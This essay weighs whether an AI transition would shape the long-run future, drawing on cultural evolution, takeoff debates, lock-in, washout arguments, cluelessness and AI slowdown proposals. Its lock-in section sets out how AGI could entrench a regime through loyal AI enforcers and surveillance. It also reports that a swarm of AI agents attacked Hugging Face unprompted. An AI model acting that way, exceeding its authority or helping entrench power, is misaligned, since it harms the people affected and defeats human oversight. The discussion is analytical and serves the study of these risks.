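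The joint account predicts, among other things, that sociable species should become better at solving problems even when they are alone, because skills that help with social learning also help with other kinds of learning. Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, compared Sumatran orangutans, which are sociable in the wild, with the more solitary Bornean species. They tested both in zoos so that the animals' surroundings would be similar. The Sumatran orangutans solved problems better and were more cautious and restrained. This result fits the prediction, but differences between the species other than sociability could also explain it.

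Another prediction is that the process should rarely start, because a large brain uses a lot of energy and extra capacity for learning is wasted if nobody nearby has much to teach. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* describes work by Denton and colleagues, who suggest that several barriers like these explain why extensive cumulative culture is unique to humans.

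How people lived may also have helped. Migliano and Vinicius (2022) point out in *The origins of human cumulative culture* that hunter-gatherers move between camps and live and cooperate with people outside their families. This lets ideas travel much further than they could in a closed group, and makes the abilities needed to copy, teach and combine them more useful.

The joint account also reasonably explains the long delay. Bigger brains came first, but knowledge could keep growing after brains stopped. Farming, and later writing, let people support and preserve far more of it. But the account doesn't predict when these inventions would appear, and the change in climate may have mattered too.

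### What this means for machines

If individual intelligence was the main reason humans became dominant, one sufficiently intelligent machine might be enough to transform the world, because it could invent its own techniques without learning from a society. The long delay before humans built cities counts against individual intelligence as the main reason, since even the cleverest foragers did not build them.

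If humans became dominant mainly because of culture, a brilliant machine that started from nothing would be in a similar position to a brilliant forager. But companies train large language models on an enormous amount of human writing, so these systems begin with much of what people have taken thousands of years to learn and can skip most of that delay.

This inheritance leaves out many skills that people have never written down, including the local knowledge that Burke lacked. It also gives machines no advantage over people who can read the same books. To move ahead of human culture, AI systems would have to add to it and pass on what they added.

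They could do so faster than people for several reasons. *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution* points out that each human generation has more to learn than the last before it can contribute anything new. A copied AI system doesn't have to repeat its predecessor's education. If systems passed on improvements every three months, they would complete 100 rounds in the 25 years of a human generation. They might also be able to compare thousands of designs without the overload that the people making paper planes seem to have experienced.

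Having many copies of an AI system would bring limited gains. In Henrich's equation, a perfect copy loses nothing, so α is zero. But if every copy thinks and acts identically, they all make the same discoveries and mistakes, so β is also zero and skill never improves. Even if the systems explored different ideas, adding more would bring diminishing returns. Going from 1,000 systems to a million raises the gain per round by only 6.9 × β, and going from a million to a billion adds the same amount again. The equation describes people copying a craft, so it is only a rough guide to AI research, but it suggests that the variety of the systems would matter as well as their number.

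Unlike people, most current AI systems also don't learn permanently from their work. They can keep notes and send each other messages, but a company usually has to train a new model before a lesson becomes part of what the model knows. So people still decide much of what one generation of AI systems passes to the next.

### An intelligence explosion made of many minds

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, who all work with a research team at Google, apply the cultural account to AI in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026), a short article in *Science*. They think the traditional picture of a single mind improving itself until it becomes godlike is almost certainly wrong. In their view, earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of combining minds, such as larger primate groups, language, writing and bureaucracy. A Sumerian scribe who recorded grain deliveries didn't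 understand the whole economy, but the system he belonged to could manage it.

Their evidence about AI comes from research on reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. They report that two such models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, produce something like an internal debate between different points of view, with questions and corrections. Strengthening this pattern improved the models' accuracy. The pattern also increased in models trained only to reach correct answers.

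This is evidence that argument helps reasoning, but it doesn't rule out a single dominant system. The debate takes place inside one model, which one company can own and run. If a society of thought can fit inside one machine, a superintelligence could reason through internal debate and still act as a single agent.

Evans and colleagues expect eight billion people to interact with hundreds of billions of AI agents, and eventually trillions. They see early signs of this in OpenClaw, a platform for building agents that persist on a computer, and Moltbook, a social network for agents. They want institutions to keep this society in order, much as courts and markets do for people, with humans in some of the roles throughout. For example, a labour department's AI could check whether a company's hiring system discriminates.

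These proposals are sensible, but they describe how the system is meant to work. A trillion agents would be about 125 for every person, and people might have little influence over what the agents learned from each other. An intelligence explosion among many minds could pass the direction test as clearly as one in a single mind.

### Was evolution trying to build scientists?

Human evolution also seems to suggest that AI could become powerful very suddenly. Humans and chimpanzees diverged only several million years ago, and only humans developed science. AI systems may likewise seem unimpressive until a small improvement makes them vastly more capable.

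The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano replied that evolution selected chimpanzees for survival and reproduction, and that technological and scientific ability did little for either. *Changing selection pressures argument* summarises his explanation that evolution at some point began to favour abilities such as accumulating culture, and that progress on them then looked sudden because there had been almost no pressure to develop them before. But AI developers aim for useful abilities all along, so an AI system at the chimpanzee stage should already be quite useful, and improvement should look more continuous.

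*Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* argues that before culture, each animal had to learn almost everything from scratch, and what it learned disappeared when it died. Culture removed this enormous waste, which allowed a jump in ability. AI training doesn't discard knowledge in the same way, so the author expects no equivalent jump.

Christiano's argument is convincing if developers are selecting for the abilities that matter most. But they may select for what they can easily measure, such as scores on short tests, and neglect abilities such as that of many systems to build up knowledge together over years. If they later began to train for that ability, the selection pressure on AI would change, as it once did for our ancestors. A commenter in *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)* thinks simple changes probably made our ancestors much better at accumulating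 culture. He thinks the important question is whether AI developers would miss such changes.

The dispute is also narrower than it appears. Richard Ngo questions Christiano's argument in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, but notes that the continuous progress Christiano expects would still be much faster than any mainstream forecast. Christiano's argument gives people more reason to expect warning signs without making the eventual change smaller.

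### The version of the comparison that survives

The evidence suggests that a slightly better brain was not enough to make humans dominant. Large brains existed for a very long time before people transformed the planet, and each person depended on knowledge that others had gathered. But culture alone doesn't explain human dominance either. Chimpanzees that watched a trained demonstrator for hours still couldn't learn what some children managed alone, so individual abilities clearly limit how far a culture can develop.

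A more defensible version is that humans became dominant because their minds could sustain an open-ended culture. AI would matter as much if it could discover, keep and share knowledge far faster than people do. This is harder than outperforming the cleverest person, because AI would have to outpace the whole of human society, with its libraries, laboratories and billions of workers. But the individual systems might need only roughly human ability, if there were enough of them, they explored different ideas and each could build on what the others had learned.

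## Whether the effects of an AI transition would last

Even if AI came to outpace all of human society, its arrival might make little difference to the very long run. The different ways the transition could go might all lead to much the same outcome, or their outcomes might differ at first and the differences fade within a few centuries. AI passes the dependence test only if neither happens.

### Significance, persistence and contingency

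MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, offer a way to put numbers on this. They start with an event and a state of affairs that the event helps to bring about. Persistence is how long that state lasts. Contingency is the share of that time that would not have happened without the event. Significance is the average value per year of the extra time. Multiplying them gives the value the event adds:

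Value added = significance × persistence × contingency

Suppose a campaign persuades a town to build a bridge worth 10 units a year, and the town has a bridge for the next 100 years. Without the campaign, it would have built one 20 years later. Contingency is the share of that time when the town has a bridge only because of the campaign, which is 20 ÷ 100, or 0.2. The campaign therefore adds 10 × 100 × 0.2 = 200 units. If the town kept a bridge for 10,000 years, contingency would fall to 0.002 and the campaign would still add 200 units. Bringing forward something that would have happened anyway adds only the value of the extra years at the start, however long the thing lasts.

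| Transition | Significance | Persistence so far | Contingency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human intelligence | Very large | About 300,000 years | Unclear, since no other species has done the same but one might have done so later |
| Farming | Very large | About 11,000 years | Low for farming itself, which people in at least eleven regions took up independently |
| Industry | Very large | About 250 years | Hard to judge, because it began only once |
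| AI | Possibly larger still | Too early to measure | Probably low for its arrival, possibly high for who or what controls it |

Over longer timescales, the existence of intelligent life depends less on human survival. In his 2025 Forethought essay on path-dependence, MacAskill considers a case in which humans die out but most other mammals survive. He thinks it more likely than not that another species would build a civilisation in the hundreds of millions of years the Earth has left. If none did, he gives roughly even odds that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe. If both chances are a half, our region would stay empty in only a quarter of cases. Preventing human extinction would then be worth about 75 per cent less than it first appears, provided the replacements were as good as we are.

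These are guesses, and the first seems generous, because open-ended culture has appeared only once on Earth and several barriers seem to make it hard to evolve. But the reasoning shows that even extinction, the standard example of a permanent effect, may be less contingent than it looks.

For AI, the answer depends on the feature of the transition. Several companies and governments are trying to build powerful AI, so its arrival doesn't depend on any one of them. But the goals of the first very capable systems, and who controls them, could easily turn out differently.

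### Why order might matter more than arrival

Bostrom's Technological Completion Conjecture supports this distinction. It holds that if research continues, all possible capabilities will eventually be developed. Bostrom gives two reasons to expect this even of neglected capabilities. Researchers may reach one indirectly while working on something else, or general progress may make the neglected route so easy that it takes very little effort.

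The conjecture could be false. Some technology might be physically possible but so difficult that nobody could develop it even with unlimited time. People might also never develop something within their reach, even if research continued in other areas. If research stopped altogether, the conjecture would no longer apply.

If it is roughly true, however, trying to prevent a technology forever is usually hopeless, but people can still influence when it arrives, what arrives before it and how it is used. One world might learn to make deadly viruses ten years before it learns to stop them, while another learns the two in the opposite order. After ten years both worlds have both technologies, so the order makes a lasting difference only if something irreversible happens in between, such as a pandemic that kills everyone.

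Bostrom makes a similar point by comparing humanity to a rocket in mid-air. He sees the present human condition as an unstable one between extinction and technological maturity, the point at which people have invented essentially everything important that can be invented. A civilisation in between has enough technology to destroy itself but not enough to make itself secure, so it probably won't stay there.

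Suppose, for example, that each century brings a 1 per cent chance of extinction and a 2 per cent chance of reaching a secure maturity. After 10,000 years, the chance that neither has happened is only about 5 per cent. The eventual chance of extinction is one in three. If people halved the chance of extinction per century, the eventual chance would fall to one in five. A modest change made during the unstable period would have permanent effects because neither end state can be reversed.

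The word "secure" is the weak point, because even after technological maturity had settled what a civilisation could do, its members might keep changing their minds for millions of years about what to do. Early choices about values or government would last only if something prevented later changes.

### How lock-in could work

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) gives the most detailed account of how the effects of an AI transition could last. It takes artificial general intelligence (AGI) to mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. It argues that AGI would make it possible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years.

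The first step is to preserve the goal exactly. Writing does this badly, because nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think about a technology they never imagined. A stored AI system that had learned its founders' views in great detail could answer such questions. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton whenever a dispute arose over the American constitution, instead of asking the Supreme Court to interpret it.

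Computers can also correct copying errors by comparing several copies and keeping the version that most of them share. If each copy of a piece of data had a one in a thousand chance of going wrong between checks, the majority of three copies would be wrong about three times in a million, and the majority of five about once in 100 million. This works only if the copies fail independently, so the institution would keep them in different parts of the world.

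The second step is to build AI systems that keep pursuing the stored goal. Systems that act in the world have to learn, and learning might change their goals. Finnveden and colleagues suggest resetting them often to an earlier, well-tested state, and having fresh copies of the original check the decisions of copies that have learned more. A very cautious institution could ban whole areas of philosophy or halt technological progress, so that no new ideas would challenge its values.

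The third step is to keep out rivals. A government today relies on soldiers, police and officials who may refuse to obey. If loyal AI systems did all their work, neither a strike nor a mutiny could bring the government down. MacAskill imagines Stalin training AI systems to copy his personality and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with them.

Surveillance would be affordable too. In 2022, hardware that probably had at least the computing power of a human brain rented for about $10 an hour. Using it to watch one person around the clock would have cost about $88,000 a year in computing. The price of computing has fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. Even at the slowest rate, the cost would drop below $15,000 after ten years and to about $2,400 after twenty.

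The last step is to settle space, since the Earth will eventually become uninhabitable. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* points out that the solar system's unclaimed resources could provide about a billion times as much energy as the sunlight that reaches the Earth. A country or company that seized them first could turn a temporary technological lead into a permanent one without fighting anyone. MacAskill adds that if star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever receives them first could keep them indefinitely, even without a world government.

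Making the effects of an AI transition last is only partly an engineering problem. Storing data reliably is a solved problem, and sending small probes to other stars appears to need no new physics. Building AI systems that reliably pursue the goals their designers intend is an unsolved engineering problem, and Finnveden and colleagues are less sure of that step than of the others. But keeping out rivals depends mostly on politics. Their argument assumes an institution that already dominates the world, and they don't try to show that one is likely to arise. Dividing up the stars is also a political question.

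They claim only that lock-in would be feasible. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years. Karnofsky relied on a similar idea in his case for the most important century. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, he calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

### Would anyone try?

History gives plenty of reason to think that some people would try to lock in their values. Forethought's essay cites Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. The crusade killed about 200,000 people, and by 1350 the sect had disappeared from Europe. People who sincerely believe in their values also have a reason to protect them, since leaving the future open means accepting that fascists might one day take over. Rulers who expected to live for centuries would want security for selfish reasons.

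To last a million years, a government would not have to plan that far ahead at the start. MacAskill describes one that makes itself safe for 10 years, uses that time to make itself safe for another 20, then for another 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

The idea is plausible, but it depends on the risk of falling at each stage as well as on the stage's length. If the government had a 10 per cent chance of falling at every stage, it would have about a one in six chance of surviving the 17 stages needed to last a million years. That is high for such a long time, but the chance would keep shrinking towards zero as more stages passed. If the risk started at 10 per cent and halved with each new stage, the government would have about an 81 per cent chance of lasting for ever. Escape velocity in the full sense therefore requires rulers to remove dangers faster than new ones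 appear.

An effect can last even if a ruler could reverse it. MacAskill prefers the term "persistent path-dependence" because a dictator might be able to give up power but never choose to. He also thinks people could shape the long run by accident. If the United States led the transition and built its constitutional ideas into AI systems, the founders of 1787 would have influenced the far future without knowing that computers were possible.

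### How quickly effects fade

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney illustrates the disagreement about persistence by comparing two uses of a million dollars. Spending it on public health in poor countries yields about 10,000 extra years of healthy life. Spending it on pandemic research slightly raises the chance that civilisation survives the next thousand years, and the question is how long that benefit would last.

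Later events can cancel the effect of research that saves a civilisation. A war might destroy the civilisation anyway. Or, if the civilisation had died out without the research, another species might have built a new one. After either kind of event, it no longer matters whether anyone funded the research. Tarsney calls these "exogenous nullifying events".

How long an effect lasts depends on r, the chance per year that an event ends it. If r is constant, the effect lasts 1/r years on average, and its chance of surviving t years is about e^(−rt).

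| Chance per year of cancelling the effect (r) | Average duration | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Chance of lasting a million years | Chance of lasting a billion years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1,000 years | 37% | Practically zero | Practically zero |
| 0.000001 | A million years | 99.9% | 37% | Practically zero |
| 0.000000001 | A billion years | Over 99.9% | 99.9% | 37% |

How much r matters depends on whether civilisation expands into space. Tarsney considers one model in which people stay on Earth and the value of civilisation levels off, and another in which they spread through space and its potential value grows with the cube of time. In a simplified version of the first model, the total value of the effect is proportional to 1/r, so dividing r by ten multiplies that value by ten. In the second, the total is proportional to 1/r⁴, so the same change multiplies it by 10,000.

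Nobody knows r, and averaging over its possible values tends to give a long expected duration. If r has a 90 per cent chance of being 0.001 and a 10 per cent chance of being 0.000001, the expected duration is 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 1,000,000 = 100,900 years, and over 99 per cent of that comes from the less likely value. For this reason, Tarsney finds that the case for focusing on the far future is fairly robust if we simply maximise expected value. On some plausible views of the world, however, the case depends on tiny probabilities of enormous value, and he thinks people can reasonably object to that.

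### The washout argument

Other philosophers think r is far too high for anything we do to matter on the longest timescales. Schwitzgebel, in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, argues that we cannot be justified in believing that any current action will have a non-negligible good influence a billion years from now. An action can make a difference that far ahead only if every link in a very long chain of causes holds. If the chain has a 50 per cent chance of breaking each century, its chance of lasting a billion years is a decimal with about three million zeros before the first nonzero digit.

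Schwitzgebel also tries assumptions that favour his opponents. He grants a 1 per cent chance that people nearly eliminate existential risk and lock in good values within 10,000 years. If they succeed, he supposes, the result has only a 1 per cent chance of washing out every million years. Even then, the result has about a 0.004 per cent chance of lasting the full billion years.

This is a useful warning about how quickly small risks add up, but the answer depends heavily on a rate that nobody can measure. If the chance of washing out were 0.1 per cent per million years instead of 1 per cent, about 37 per cent of locked-in futures would last a billion years, more than 8,000 times as many. A billion years is also a very demanding test. At Schwitzgebel's generous rate, good values would last 100 million years on average, and an AI transition that shaped the next 100 million years would be a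 watershed by any ordinary standard.

His more direct objection to lock-in is that a system rigid enough to keep the same values for ever might be unable to respond to dangers its designers had not foreseen. He also doubts that anyone could bind later generations to our values if those generations were creative and intelligent. MacAskill would reply that people may be able to design their successors and choose what they want, so that nobody wishes to rebel. That may answer the doubt about binding later generations, but it makes the problem of rigidity more serious, because a population that never questions its instructions may be slow to notice that they have stopped working. An institution could allow some change, for example through voting, but its founders would then have less control over what it became.

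Another version of Schwitzgebel's argument does not depend on r. If the universe lasts for ever, any action may have infinitely many good effects and infinitely many bad ones. Adding them up is like subtracting infinity from infinity, which has no definite answer, and even a small chance that the universe is like this leaves the total undefined. This is a difficulty for anyone who wants to total up all future value, but it applies equally to giving money to charity and burning down a neighbour's house, so the problem is not specific to AI.

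### Competition, convergence and later upheavals

Effects can also disappear because different starting points lead to the same result. If many groups compete to spread through space, those that put everything into growth might end up with most of the stars, whatever the others valued at the beginning. Finnveden and colleagues think AGI could weaken this pressure. A group that cared about music could have its AI systems expand as fast as possible and turn to music later, so caring about music would barely slow its expansion. This works only if AI systems compete equally well whatever their final goals are, and if the group still cares about music when the expansion is over.

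Moral reflection could also lead different societies to converge on the same values. If everyone who thought carefully for long enough reached the same conclusions, it would hardly matter whose values prevailed at first. Finnveden and colleagues accept that only institutions that refused to do some of the thinking could then remain different. That exception may be large, because a dictator surrounded by obedient machines would never have to hear an opposing argument.

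A third possibility is that a later transition overturns whatever the AI transition settles. New technologies have often changed people's values. Farming brought larger groups together and probably made people more accepting of hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. A civilisation should run out of such technologies as it approaches technological maturity, but nobody knows how far away that is.

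*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* expects AI to bring many hard-to-reverse decisions within a short time, including who may claim resources in space and what rights digital beings should have. If so, early decisions could matter mainly because they determine who makes the later ones. A country that controlled the best AI systems when the rules for space were written would have a large say in those rules, even if its original government no longer existed.

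### What the historical record can show

Rulers have often tried to make their arrangements permanent, and nearly all have failed. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years. The Aztec empire lasted about a century before Spanish invaders and their local allies destroyed it. MacAskill argues, however, that past upheaval need not continue, just as a ball in a roulette wheel moves wildly until it settles in a slot.

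Finnveden and colleagues make the stronger reply by asking why earlier regimes fell. They identify four causes: foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, new technologies that favour new values, and rebellion. A dominant institution that ran on AI could in principle remove each of these, so they don't think the failures of human regimes are strong evidence that such an institution wouldn't last.

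But removing most of the causes would not be enough for an institution to last a million years. If each of the four has a 0.1 per cent chance per year of causing collapse, an institution would last about 250 years on average. If AI removed three of them, the average would rise only to 1,000 years. To average a million years, the institution would have to make all four extremely rare and face no unforeseen fifth cause. Finnveden and colleagues admit that they cannot identify and exclude every possible source of drift.

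Each cause may also matter less on its own than it seems to. For example, an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg suggests that without ageing, the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer. Dictators mostly lose power in other ways, so living for centuries would help a ruler very little unless AI also protected him from rivals.

The record is also too short to test the boldest claims, since the oldest written documents are only about 5,000 years old. Even if an institution had survived unchanged since then, we could not tell whether its r was one in 10,000 or one in a million, because it would probably have lasted this long in either case. Successful religions and constitutions show that values can outlive their founders by centuries or even millennia, but we notice them because they survived, while most of their competitors have been forgotten.

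Extinction is the best historical example of a lasting effect, and nobody has to maintain it. Species that people have hunted to extinction have not evolved again. If an AI transition killed everyone, its effects would last without surveillance or error correction, even if another species eventually built a civilisation.

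## Whether we can know which actions improve the long-run future

If an AI transition could change everything that comes after it, people have a strong reason to influence it, but they still need to know which actions would improve the outcome. The donor who chose between two programmes assumed that programme B raised the chance of a good result. If it might lower that chance instead, she can't decide whether to fund it from the size of the stakes alone. Philosophers call this problem cluelessness, which means being unable to say whether an action's total long-run effects are good or bad in expectation.

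### Unknown effects that cancel out

The philosopher James Lenman described the problem in 2000. He imagined a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman, who turns out to be a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Almost anything we do slightly changes who meets whom and when they have children, so it changes who exists for the rest of history. Lenman argued that consequentialism, the view that only consequences make an act right or wrong, can't guide us if we can't foresee most of the consequences. Hilary Greaves, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks the problem is just as bad for other plausible moral theories, since consequences matter in those theories too.

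*Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, an EA Forum post replying to Lenman, argues that effects we know nothing about give us no reason to act either way. On this view, saving a child still has an expected value of one life saved. The child might be an ancestor of a future tyrant, but a tyrant is just as likely to be born if the child dies.

The two chances have to be almost exactly equal for this to work. Suppose the rescue does 1 unit of foreseeable good, and its unforeseen effects are either a million units of good or a million of harm. If both are equally likely, they cancel and the rescue is worth 1 unit, but if the chance of harm is 50.00005 per cent, the rescue is worth nothing.

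### Real arguments on both sides

In a 2016 paper, Greaves accepted that unknown effects cancel in cases like the rescue, which she called cases of simple cluelessness. Complex cluelessness, a harder problem, arises when we have some reason to think that one action's long-run effects will tend to be better than another's, some reason to think they will tend to be worse, and no clear way to weigh these reasons.

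For example, protecting children from malaria might increase the population, or it might lead parents to have fewer children because they expect more of them to survive. A larger population might produce more inventions, as Kremer argued, or it might use up resources faster. These arguments aren't symmetrical, so we can't assume that they cancel out.

The donor's programme B was worth 5,000 units when the chance of a watershed was 0.5. Suppose there is a probability q that it does equal harm instead:

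Expected value of B = 5,000 × (1 − q) − 5,000 × q = 5,000 × (1 − 2q)

| Chance that B does harm (q) | Expected value of B |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 |
| 0.1 | 4,000 |
| 0.4 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | −1,000 |

If she is sure that q is 0.5, B is worth exactly as much as doing nothing. But she may be unable to defend any single number. If all she can say is that q lies between 0.4 and 0.6, B is worth anything from 1,000 units to minus 1,000. She should fund B at some values in this range and not at others, and she has no reason to prefer any one value.

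This differs from a tie, which a small bonus would break. If funding B also brought a guaranteed benefit of 100 units, its value would range from minus 900 to 1,100, and she would still be unable to reach a verdict.

Critics of ranges say she should make her best guess and act on it. Refusing to choose a number can also make her miss a certain gain. Suppose one bet pays 11 units if B helps and loses 10 if it harms, while a second bet does the reverse. With q anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, neither bet clearly beats declining, so she may turn both down, even though together they would guarantee her a profit of 1 unit. This is a real weakness in how people use ranges, but it doesn't help her find the right number. B is worth 200 units if her best guess is 0.48 and minus 200 if it is 0.52, and she may have no evidence that favours either guess.

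She might decide to fund programme A, which treats a disease and seems safe. *Maximal Cluelessness* (Mogensen 2021) explains why this may not solve the problem. It compares the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bed nets, with the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to seriously ill children. The nets do far more good in the short run. But saving lives also affects population, economic growth and perhaps the risk of extinction, and these effects could matter much more than the lives saved.

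Mogensen uses the maximality rule, under which an option is permissible unless some alternative is better on every probability in the range. If the long-run effects of bed nets are unclear enough, neither charity is better than the other across the whole range, so a donor may choose either. Most people find this very hard to believe. Mogensen concludes that we lack a convincing theory of choice that takes the long run seriously, admits how uncertain we are and still supports the usual rankings of charities.

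### Should AI come sooner or later?

The speed of AI development is a good example of complex cluelessness. The arguments form a deliberation ladder, in which each new consideration reverses the last:

1. AI should come sooner, because delay means going without its benefits. Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, believes it could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. He runs Anthropic, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.
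2. AI should come later if that makes it safer, because a disaster could destroy all the benefits permanently. In 2003 Bostrom argued that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.
3. Responsible developers shouldn't hold back, because their rivals won't wait. Amodei says that not building AI may simply leave it to authoritarian powers.
4. AI should come somewhat later, because people need time to prepare. In his 2014 talk, Bostrom wanted it to arrive "a little bit slower" than it otherwise would. Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, hoping to gain an extra year or two for safety work.
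5. AI should come sooner, because people are dying while they wait. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that disease, ageing and other causes kill 170,000 people a day.
6. Developers should move quickly at first and slow down near the end. Bostrom's slogan is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A short pause does the most good once highly capable AI exists but has not yet gone into general use, because researchers can then test the real system.

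Bostrom and Amodei each appear on several rungs, so the reversals don't just reflect disagreement between optimists and pessimists. Both accept most of these considerations and have to decide how much each one matters.

Amodei thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because the AI models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He compares such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the development of better AI, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. He worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet.

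### Ten million years or five months

Bostrom's arguments from 2003 and 2026 seem to contradict each other, but they count different people.

The 2003 argument includes everyone who might ever live. On cautious assumptions, Bostrom estimated that we lose over ten trillion potential human lives for each second we delay settling our supercluster of galaxies. But the future is so long that even this loss is comparatively small. If civilisation could flourish for a billion years, a delay of 10 million years would lose 1 per cent of that time. A one-percentage-point risk of extinction would mean the same expected loss.

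On this view, the length of a realistic delay hardly matters. Waiting ten years would use up only a hundred-millionth of the billion years, so it would be worthwhile if it cut existential risk by more than one in 100 million. But if waiting raised the risk even slightly, it would be a mistake. The choice therefore depends on whether delay makes a disaster more or less likely, and the other rungs differ on this.

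The 2026 paper counts only people who are alive now. In its simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and about 1,400 years with it, because medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone immediately, launching it increases life expectancy when:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds whenever x is below about 97 per cent. That limit depends heavily on the promised 1,400 years. If superintelligence gave people only 60 years instead of 40, the limit would be 33 per cent.

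Launching now may be better than never launching, but waiting a while could be better still. Bostrom's next model lets the risk fall by a fixed share each year as safety research advances, while people continue to die of other causes. His formula gives these waiting times:

| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year | Risk falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
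| 5% | No wait | No wait | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | No wait | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | No wait | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

Very slow safety progress makes waiting pointless, and very fast progress finishes the work early. The longest delays come in between.

When the risk is already low, a one-percentage-point reduction is worth only about five months of delay in this model, compared with 10 million years in the 2003 argument. Bostrom noted in 2003 that anyone who cares only about existing people would have to balance safety against speed. The two results therefore differ mainly because of a moral choice about whom to count, and evidence about AI would not remove that difference.

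The five-month figure is probably too low even for someone who counts only existing people. In the model, 2.5 per cent of people die each year, which gives an average of 40 years of remaining life. But the actual toll of 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.8 per cent of the world's population. The model therefore overstates deaths in the first years of delay by a factor of about three. At the actual death rate, a one-percentage-point reduction in risk would justify a delay of a little over a year.

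People would choose different launch dates. Bostrom notes that those who are old, sick or poor have less to lose from an early launch and less time to wait for a late one. Giving extra weight to the worst-off therefore usually favours a shorter delay.

*Full Speed Ahead*, a critical essay, treats Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as a case for speeding up AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom says his analysis doesn't by itself support any policy, and he leaves the interests of possible future generations for later work. In a discussion of the paper on LessWrong, a reply that appears to be his suggests treating its viewpoint as one caucus in a moral parliament. That is reasonable, but people can easily quote the 97 per cent figure without the assumptions behind it.

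### Would a slowdown reduce the risk?

People who agree that safety matters most still disagree about whether to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable. He instead proposed a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before companies could use a much more capable model to help build its successors.

Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks this falls far short. He wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate a long slowdown with China, because he doubts that anyone will learn to make superintelligence safe within a year or two. Lifland, who writes for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that the waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months. The estimate is very uncertain, but it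 suggests that a rule that sounds strict can cause little delay.

Lifland's plan depends on cooperation that may not happen. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". China's *Global Times* called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold China back. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei insists no slowdown should let China overtake the United States.

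Suppose the risk of disaster is 20 per cent. A slowdown would lower it to 15 per cent if rivals also slowed down, but raise it to 25 per cent if they used the time to catch up and cut corners. The slowdown reduces the risk only if rivals are more likely than not to slow down too. Someone who puts that chance anywhere between 40 and 60 per cent is in the same position as the donor.

Bostrom lists 14 ways a pause in AI development, or a campaign for one, could backfire. For example, computer hardware could keep improving during the pause, so that AI makes a dangerous leap when the pause ends. Enforcing the pause might also require a powerful state apparatus that remains after it is no longer needed.

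The watershed claim makes one part of the problem easier. If the long-run future depends on how the AI transition goes, people can judge a slowdown by whether it makes the transition more likely to go well, without tracing its effects through a billion years of history. Evidence about treaties, rival companies and safety tests can help them judge this. But they also have to know which results are worth locking in, and the evidence may not arrive until after they have to choose.

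### Robust actions

A robust action is one that looks good whichever of the competing arguments is right. Amodei wants each leading AI company to let independent evaluators work inside it with roughly the same access as employees. Lifland also supports this, although he disagrees with Amodei about a pause. Evaluators could show whether a company was keeping its safety promises, which would be useful whether or not AI development slowed down.

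But an action can look robust only because nobody has found the argument against it. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* warns that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk, even though research on making AI safer seems as safe a choice as any. Selfish developers who value their own survival would accept more risk than humanity should. If a technique made AI just safe enough for them, they might therefore launch it when they would otherwise have waited.

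This shows that agreement between people like Amodei and Lifland is limited evidence, since they may all have missed the same consideration. Safety research could still be beneficial, because a large enough improvement in safety would outweigh the effect.

### Keeping options open and learning more

Bostrom's advice to avoid irreversible actions and look for missing arguments works best when people will know more later. Suppose B has a q of 0.5, so acting now has an expected value of zero. If the donor could wait and learn for certain whether B helps, she would fund it only if it does, and waiting would be worth 2,500 units. Waiting would be worth 500 units if her research gave the right answer only 60 per cent of the time, and nothing if she learned nothing from it.

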